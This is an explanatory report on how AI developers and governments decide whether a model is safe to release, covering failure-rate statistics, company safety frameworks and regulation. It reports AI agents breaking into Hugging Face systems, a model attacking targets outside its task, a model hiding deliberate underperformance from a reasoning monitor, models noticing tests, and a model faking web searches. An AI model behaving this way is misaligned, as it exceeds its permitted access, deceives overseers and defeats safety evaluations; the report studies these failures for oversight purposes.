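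Developers with access to past conversations can better estimate how often a new model will fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next answer, and counted the failures. Their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates that later occurred in real use. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, and the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, which engineers can fix. Rare disasters are harder to forecast, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of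 one million.

For systems with a narrower job, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the operating conditions as a probability distribution, drawing tests from it, and fixing both error rates beforehand. It warns that collecting enough labelled tests usually takes a long time.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest, so related prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Once he allowed for questions that shared a passage, the uncertainty in the score was three times as large, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. Kaur's rough correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is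 the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts count as about 88 independent ones. A run with no failures then supports a failure rate below about 3.4% instead of 1%.

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon learns from each refusal, and once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it and share it. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on random prompts therefore gives little protection against him. Developers can hire experts to attack the model in the same way, but by Kaur's count, a hundred prompts that each build on the last answer are only one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch. One trial can still be very informative. If it would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, withstanding it is as strong a sign of safety as getting through about 4,400 prompts without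 a failure on a benchmark designed to detect a 0.1% failure rate. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real figures on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

Rewording can also change the result. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that leading language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5–20% after minor changes to a prompt. The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), by Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, including Perl. They gave 11 open models 160 dangerous requests, each formatted and phrased in 20 slightly different ways. The gap between a model's best and worst safety scores across these versions was at least 5% for most models and 20% for one, Mixtral 8x7B. The figure is therefore a spread in average scores, and does not show how many individual requests changed from refusal to compliance.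 The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so "leading" overstates their standing. Some spread would also arise by chance with only 160 requests.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 370 harmful requests in a standard wording and four others, such as a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. The average failure rate changed little across wordings, but depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 15% of requests in the standard wording and on 28% in at least one of the five. Chance does not explain this, since repeating the standard wording five times never changed the verdict in the two models they checked. *Specification-Based Testing of Large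 Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which refused a benchmark request but did not refuse consistently when the wording varied.

A gate can allow for this by testing several wordings of each request and failing the request if any of them gets an unsafe answer. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, about three wordings found 85% of the requests that failed in any of the five. The developer should check harmless requests in the same way, because rewording also caused the models to refuse 6–18% of those they had answered in the standard wording.

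### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the failure rate a company will tolerate and the lower rate its gate allows in the test. The invented chatbot's gate had none. The company tolerated a failure rate of 5% on hostile prompts and passed any build that failed at most 50 of 1,000, so a build with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would have passed slightly more than half the time. To cut that chance to 5%, the company would have to allow at most 38 failures, a pass mark of 96.2%. Build 3, which scored 95.9%, would not have been released. But the stricter gate would also block a build with a true failure rate of 4% more than half the time, even though that build is better than the company requires.

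The margin must be larger when an AI model grades the answers, as is common in large tests, because the AI judge also makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set a pass mark in this case. People grade a small sample to measure how often the judge flags bad answers and how often it wrongly flags good ones. The developer uses those rates to calculate how often the judge would flag answers from a model exactly at the limit, then sets the pass mark below that figure to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the two rates.

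Suppose the limit is again 5%, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. For a model at the limit, the judge would flag 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25% of all answers. If the judge grades 10,000 answers and people grade 2,000 others, of which 100 are bad, Feng and colleagues' formula puts the pass mark at about 8.3%. Most of the gap between 9.25% and 8.3% comes from uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, so the developer would gain more from extra human grading than from more test answers.

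Neither calculation accounts for differences between the test and real use. To allow for those, a developer needs a record of how far off its past forecasts were. If real failure rates were up to five times the forecast, a developer that tolerates one failure in 1,000 could require a forecast of no more than one in 5,000. No such record exists for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the developer has to judge how large a margin to leave.

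### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

The calculations so far assume a tolerated failure rate, which Levy and Perl want a public authority to set. In the first stage of their proposal, before any testing, the authority publicly sets the highest failure probability it will accept and the operating domain, meaning the range of variation in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system must handle. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which reflects a number of accidents that society has implicitly accepted.

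In the second stage, the developer tests the system with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't require access to its inner workings. For a system that recognises images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random set of images from one category, such as pedestrians, that the system classifies correctly.
2. Make many altered copies of each image within the operating domain.
3. For each copy, record how confident the system is in its strongest wrong answer.
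4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and if they don't, try to rescale them so that they do.
5. Use the curve to calculate how often an altered copy would push a wrong answer above a set level of confidence.
6. Average the results over all the images and add an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one.

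The system gets a certificate only if the resulting upper bound is within the authority's limit. Others can repeat the test on the same terms, and the developer must repeat it after any material update.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with a car's automatic emergency brake. They set the limit at one failure per billion operating hours and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each hazard by how often the car encounters it. The example, which they call a proof of concept, is a worked plan, because they report no measured failure rate or certificate for an actual braking system.

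They also give no sample size, although they point out that a developer can calculate one with Hoeffding's inequality. For 99% confidence, the formula is n = ln(1/0.01) / (2 × margin²). With a margin of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. A run of about 4.6 billion images without a failure would give the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare.

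The normality assumption is a more basic weakness. RoMA uses the bell curve to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the sample. But a one-in-a-billion failure lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a thousand samples seldom include one beyond four, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve where there are no data. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, checked RoMA against exact calculations on small networks and found it accurate to within one percentage point. That is a good result for ordinary failure rates, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

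The same study shows where the assumption fails for language models. It used two versions of BERT, a small model by current standards, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normal even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still close. For one version, it estimated that 94.4% of typing errors were harmless, and a full count gave 94.6%. This suggests that RoMA can be accurate for failure rates near 5%, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate for rare failures.

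Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost when the scores aren't normal. They suggest narrowing the operating domain until the scores fit, or testing every possible variation where there are few enough. Narrowing could make the certificate much less useful. For example, it might cover synonyms but exclude typing errors, which every user makes. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. RoMA needs a fixed set of labels because it records the strongest wrong answer. A chatbot that writes free text has no such set, so someone would first have to turn its answers into labels.

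An authority could set the limit and the operating domain without adopting RoMA. If the limit were a 1% failure rate on a defined kind of request, a developer could meet the standard by running 300 independent trials without a failure, and without assuming a bell curve. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has yet set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI.

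## Gates on dangerous capabilities

Because there is no public limit to meet, the companies that build the most capable models have written their own release rules for the most serious dangers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic's announcement of the policy's third version (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

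The frameworks all let a company release a model that is below the capability threshold for stronger safeguards, or one above it if the safeguards are sufficient. A high score on a test of dangerous ability therefore doesn't stop a release by itself, but the company must also decide whether it can control what the model does.

### Measuring the danger

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards even while developing it.

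The biology tests for the High level are close to an ordinary pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives four results for Astra, which the company released in September 2026.

| Test of laboratory knowledge | Mark | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
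| Hands-on knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI set the mark for three of the tests near the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the test of hands-on knowledge, it used the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The last column allows for users who get around the model's refusals. This changed the outcome on the hands-on test, where Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined to answer another 16 in full. Counting both put it above the mark. Astra exceeded three of the four marks, and OpenAI treated it as High.

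These marks compare the model with scientists, but they don't show how many more attacks would follow if the public could use a model that beats most scientists at spotting laboratory errors.

The marks for the Critical level rest on less evidence. OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, and Astra scored below the mark on all four tests. On one, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI estimated the marks for the three newest tests largely from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult.

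### Judging the safeguards

The second part of OpenAI's rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They are also supposed to set a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, so this part of the rule can also involve numbers. But OpenAI has no formula for combining those numbers into a residual risk, and no figure for how much residual risk is too much.

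The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for better safeguards or a different kind of release. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

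*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, two executives could read the same evidence, reach opposite decisions, and both be following the framework.

Safeguards are harder to turn into a pass-fail test than capabilities are. Testers can show that a model has an ability by watching it do the task once. To show that safeguards work, they have to anticipate everything attackers will try after release, including methods nobody has invented yet. A company could meet a fixed threshold just by stopping last year's attacks. This justifies some judgement, but it doesn't explain why a company can't name a few unacceptable results in advance.

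### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. It defined the second and third levels in detail and left the fourth and higher ones largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about what such models could do.

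On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a comprehensive rewrite, partly because its tests no longer gave clear results. By then its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, but passing such easy tests is only weak evidence of danger. The company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it had no strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

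The company supported an extensive wet-lab trial, a study that involves real laboratory work, to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a new model every three, the result describes a model that is three releases old. If that model gave people dangerous help, the newest one probably would too. But the newest one might give such help even if the old one didn't, so a slow trial can hardly ever rule out a danger.

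Anthropic had difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research as well as with biology. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. According to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026), ruling out that the model had reached it had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, the company published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

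Ambiguity was only part of the reason for the rewrite. A company that can't tell whether a model is above a threshold can assume that it is, and Anthropic had been doing this. It applied its third-level safeguards in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable. But it feared that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards required at higher levels, and cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Governments, which might have helped or imposed the same rules on everyone, had moved slowly. If Anthropic had kept the old rule and continued to treat doubtful models as dangerous, it might eventually have had to stop releasing new models while its competitors carried on.

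### Public goals in place of commitments

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments", though it promises to grade its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report, which explains how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, estimates the overall risk, and discusses any gap between the company's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

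In its defence, Anthropic argues that it would have been worse to define the fourth and fifth levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, because that would have kept the commitments in name only. A company that expects to break a promise should say so early, and Anthropic did so before it reached the higher levels.

Anthropic's own account supports part of the case against the change. Anthropic says the old policy worked as a "forcing function". Staff built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content because the third level required them, and a model could not launch without the safeguards. If the company misses a roadmap goal, it faces only some embarrassment. Some of the goals were also about activity more than safety. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security, and Anthropic counted it as achieved in April, once the projects had started. Other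 goals are much more demanding, such as developing a way to attack its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme.

Anthropic's old commitments were never strictly binding, since the company could rewrite them and did. But to release a model without the required safeguards, it had to break its policy or change it in public, which made a bad decision easy to notice. Now, where it falls short of its recommendations for the industry, it can release the model and describe the gap in a report. This is a weaker gate, although it is more candid than an empty promise.

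Anthropic has since revised the details. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company may pause development whenever it sees fit, without requiring it to. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the August revision changed thresholds again. None of the three spring updates turned the public goals back into commitments.

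### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

In the summer of 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some experts thought this might mean that OpenAI had already crossed its own red lines, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI had rated its models up to then, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High under its framework.

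On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Under the new rules, when the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being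 monitored.

The company restarted a large training run on August 28. On September 1 it rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. On September 3 it released Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did stop some of its most valuable work, at what it called "great cost". But it never announced a period in which Astra was officially Critical and the safeguards were not ready. Astra's rating was uncertain before September 1, and OpenAI settled it in the same announcement in which it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI writes the Critical standard and decides when its safeguards meet it, so it can make the halt as short as it thinks right.

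OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18 it was still promising a revision, and OpenAI's copy of the September announcement links to the 2025 update. The company apparently had to apply rules it had expected to replace by then.

### The words behind the Critical rating

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can develop, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

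Parts of this are easy to check. Evaluators can test whether an exploit works and read the logs to see whether anyone helped. But "many" doesn't specify how many, "hardened" has no agreed meaning, and experts could argue at length about whether an attack is new.

OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. In 29 hours, it broke through the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences, and it needed another 12 hours to break through those of the official release. It defeated the operating system's protections within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

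An executive who wanted a lower rating could have cited Irregular and argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. To its credit, OpenAI chose the stricter reading, but the wording allowed either, and a company under more commercial pressure might choose the looser one.

The benchmark scores couldn't settle the matter, because neither of the two benchmarks had a threshold score for Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside a browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI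 reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results are better evidence of real ability than the perfect score on ExploitBench.

### What could have stopped the release

Under the two-part rule, even the worst capability score means only that safeguards are required, so Astra's release could not have been stopped unless those safeguards failed.

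The figure OpenAI publicised most was Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of requests in one of the biology sets made the same way. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

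The system card gives no minimum acceptable refusal rate. If OpenAI had required 90%, Astra's score would have been high enough, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 88.4% to 94.4%, so a gate with a proper margin for chance would have blocked the model. It is also doubtful that 90% would be a sensible pass mark, because if attempts were independent, someone who tried eight of these prompts would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also had filters that block dangerous answers, monitors that look across conversations, and a system for banning accounts. The test left these out, but a pass mark would have to apply to the whole set of defences.

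OpenAI could have turned its jailbreak testing into a pass-fail gate by announcing beforehand that a single serious jailbreak would block the release until engineers had fixed it and a new search had found no others. It gave four outside firms extra information about how its defences worked and asked them to find jailbreaks. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then rated how severe it was, partly by how much of the model's skill remained. None of the firms found one that met the criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company put countermeasures in place but was still testing them against new attacks when it published the model's system card, so the gate might have delayed the launch.

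The other danger was that Astra would attack something without being asked. OpenAI introduced a blocking alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model respects its limits. The model must pass before employees can use it widely. This is a full gate, and it comes earlier than most, though the card gives no pass mark for it. In a related test, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in about 55% of runs at its highest effort, while Astra never did.

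Outside testers' results were less reassuring. The UK's AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. One attack in 500 runs would have been few enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, but two were too many. AISI could not tell how much of this behaviour was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples at the highest effort, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

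Astra was released despite one bad result, and several of its good results were hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, not that it does so on its own. But it weakens the first part of the rule too, because the finding that Astra is below the Critical level in biology assumes that it was trying.

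The framework has had real effects. OpenAI stopped expensive training runs and limited who could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A bad enough result would probably have delayed the model further, as the problems in August did. But outsiders can't name a result that would have kept Astra off the market, so they can't check whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

### Safety cases as developers use them

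If the second part of the rule has to be a judgement, developers can at least write down their reasoning so that others can challenge it. A safety case sets out that reasoning, but only for "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

In its ordinary form, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, which defenders do to decide what to repair first. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The argument for the ordinary version can rest on refusals and filters, but the argument for Daybreak Blue has to rest mainly on who the users are and how closely OpenAI watches them. Evidence for one is therefore of little use in judging the other.

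OpenAI's safeguards reports and Anthropic's risk reports already contain much of what a safety case needs, including the threats, the defences and an estimate of the remaining risk. In late September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that such documents are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

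Readers outside the company see only part of the argument. OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report on Astra and withheld details that could help attackers. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring, in certain circumstances, that outside experts see a risk report with few or no redactions and publish a review of the company's reasoning. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review. When one does, the reviewers can say publicly if they find the argument weak, but the policy as announced gives them no power to hold back the model.

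## Who can enforce a release gate

If one company writes the criterion, tests the model and makes the decision, it can loosen or waive the gate whenever it wants. Governments have begun to take over some of these jobs. How far each has gone depends on who writes the criterion, who runs the test, who decides on the release, and who can overrule the developer.

| Arrangement | Writes the criterion | Runs the test | Decides on release | Can overrule the developer |
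|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's rules | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer | The European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The government, in secret | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer | Nobody under the order, though the government has used other powers |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody before release; the state can seek a fine afterwards |
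| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | A state standards body | The developer; regulators and outside testers can use the same methods | The developer, subject to a regulator's filing process | The regulator |

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The Code of Practice gives these companies one detailed way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act by other means. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most advanced models, commits each signatory to a procedure before release:

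1. Identify the model's systemic risks, including several that the Code lists for everyone, such as manipulation.
2. For each risk, define measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached.
3. Test the model, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be.
4. Apply the tiers with a safety margin, and determine whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.
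5. Proceed only if they are. Otherwise withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.

The safety margin has to allow for abilities the tests missed, improvements after testing, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can exploit 50% of a set of software flaws, and its new model exploits 45%. If users of the company's models have typically achieved results ten percentage points higher than its testers did, the company should treat the result as 55% and apply the stronger safeguards.

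The Code doesn't specify where the tiers should lie or how large the margin should be. A company can also estimate a risk in words such as "moderate". For risks outside the common list, it can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. That exception keeps harms without a good metric inside the procedure, but also gives the company more room to decide what counts as acceptable.

Still, the Code goes beyond what most companies had promised on their own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter far exceeded industry practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the tiers matter because companies must decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. A company can revise its tiers later, but it must record what it changed and why.

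Each signatory must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and a report on each model. In the report, the signatory must justify its decision to proceed and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's public account of Astra included no such statement.

Developers run most of the tests. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already complied or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

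The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

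The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes recall as the Act's sharpest tool and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents.

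This gives the EU real power to overrule developers, but mostly after release. A company doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, and the Commission may learn of a problem late. 高 reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

### The United States: a voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

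President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

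The order doesn't create a release gate, because the only consequence of crossing the threshold is an invitation to share the model. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It covers only cyber abilities, so it wouldn't apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless that model was also good at hacking.

The 30-day access period was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is probably long enough for many cyber tests, since OpenAI's experts needed less than two days to get Astra through a browser's defences. It would be far too short for the kind of biology laboratory trial that Anthropic supported.

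CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the administration finalised the details of its AI framework in early August, but an official wouldn't describe them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview that other companies received. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

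Secrecy keeps the test questions out of training data and away from attackers, but it also hides mistakes, particularly because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and many of their staff already do classified work. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

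Events outside the order suggest that the government has more control than the word "voluntary" implies. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

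The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The Center is a progressive advocacy group critical of the administration, but the main facts come from the companies' own statements. These facts show that the government can take a model off the market and that a developer may delay a launch when asked. They are weaker evidence about the August framework, which didn't exist yet, and they don't show what would happen if a company refused to share a model under it.

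The June order also shows the problem with enforcing a gate without a criterion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a jailbreak, apparently found by Amazon, prompted the decision, which involved no formal testing process or agreed threshold. If any successful jailbreak were enough, the government would have to remove every leading model. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the government was worried about the model or punishing the company. A published criterion would have made it easier to tell.

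### California and New York: follow your own rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets no pass mark. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and also leaves the pass mark to the developer.

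Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the law would not have stopped Anthropic from loosening its commitments, since Anthropic did so openly and with an explanation.

This approach gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises to block any model with a failure rate above 1% can easily break that promise, and the state can prove it, whereas a violation of a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is much harder to prove. The fine is also small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, so publicity may do more than the penalty to make them keep their promises.

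Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments write stricter rules. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may allow harm to occur first. On this view, the law is meant to supply information that could later be used to set a pass mark. It shouldn't count as a release gate in the meantime, because a company can comply fully while releasing a model that its own report describes as dangerous.

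### China's numerical pass marks

China has set numerical standards for chatbot output, which the other governments have avoided doing. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and mainly targets those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

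The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, gender, age or health. The rest cover commercial violations, individual rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

| What the tester checks | Minimum bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
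|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Filtered training data, for each type such as text or images | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% and 98% acceptable |

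The main bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks to do with core values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. Testers are supposed to update all three question banks at least once a month. A service that misses any of the pass marks for its output is "non-compliant". The company has to assess the model again after an important update.

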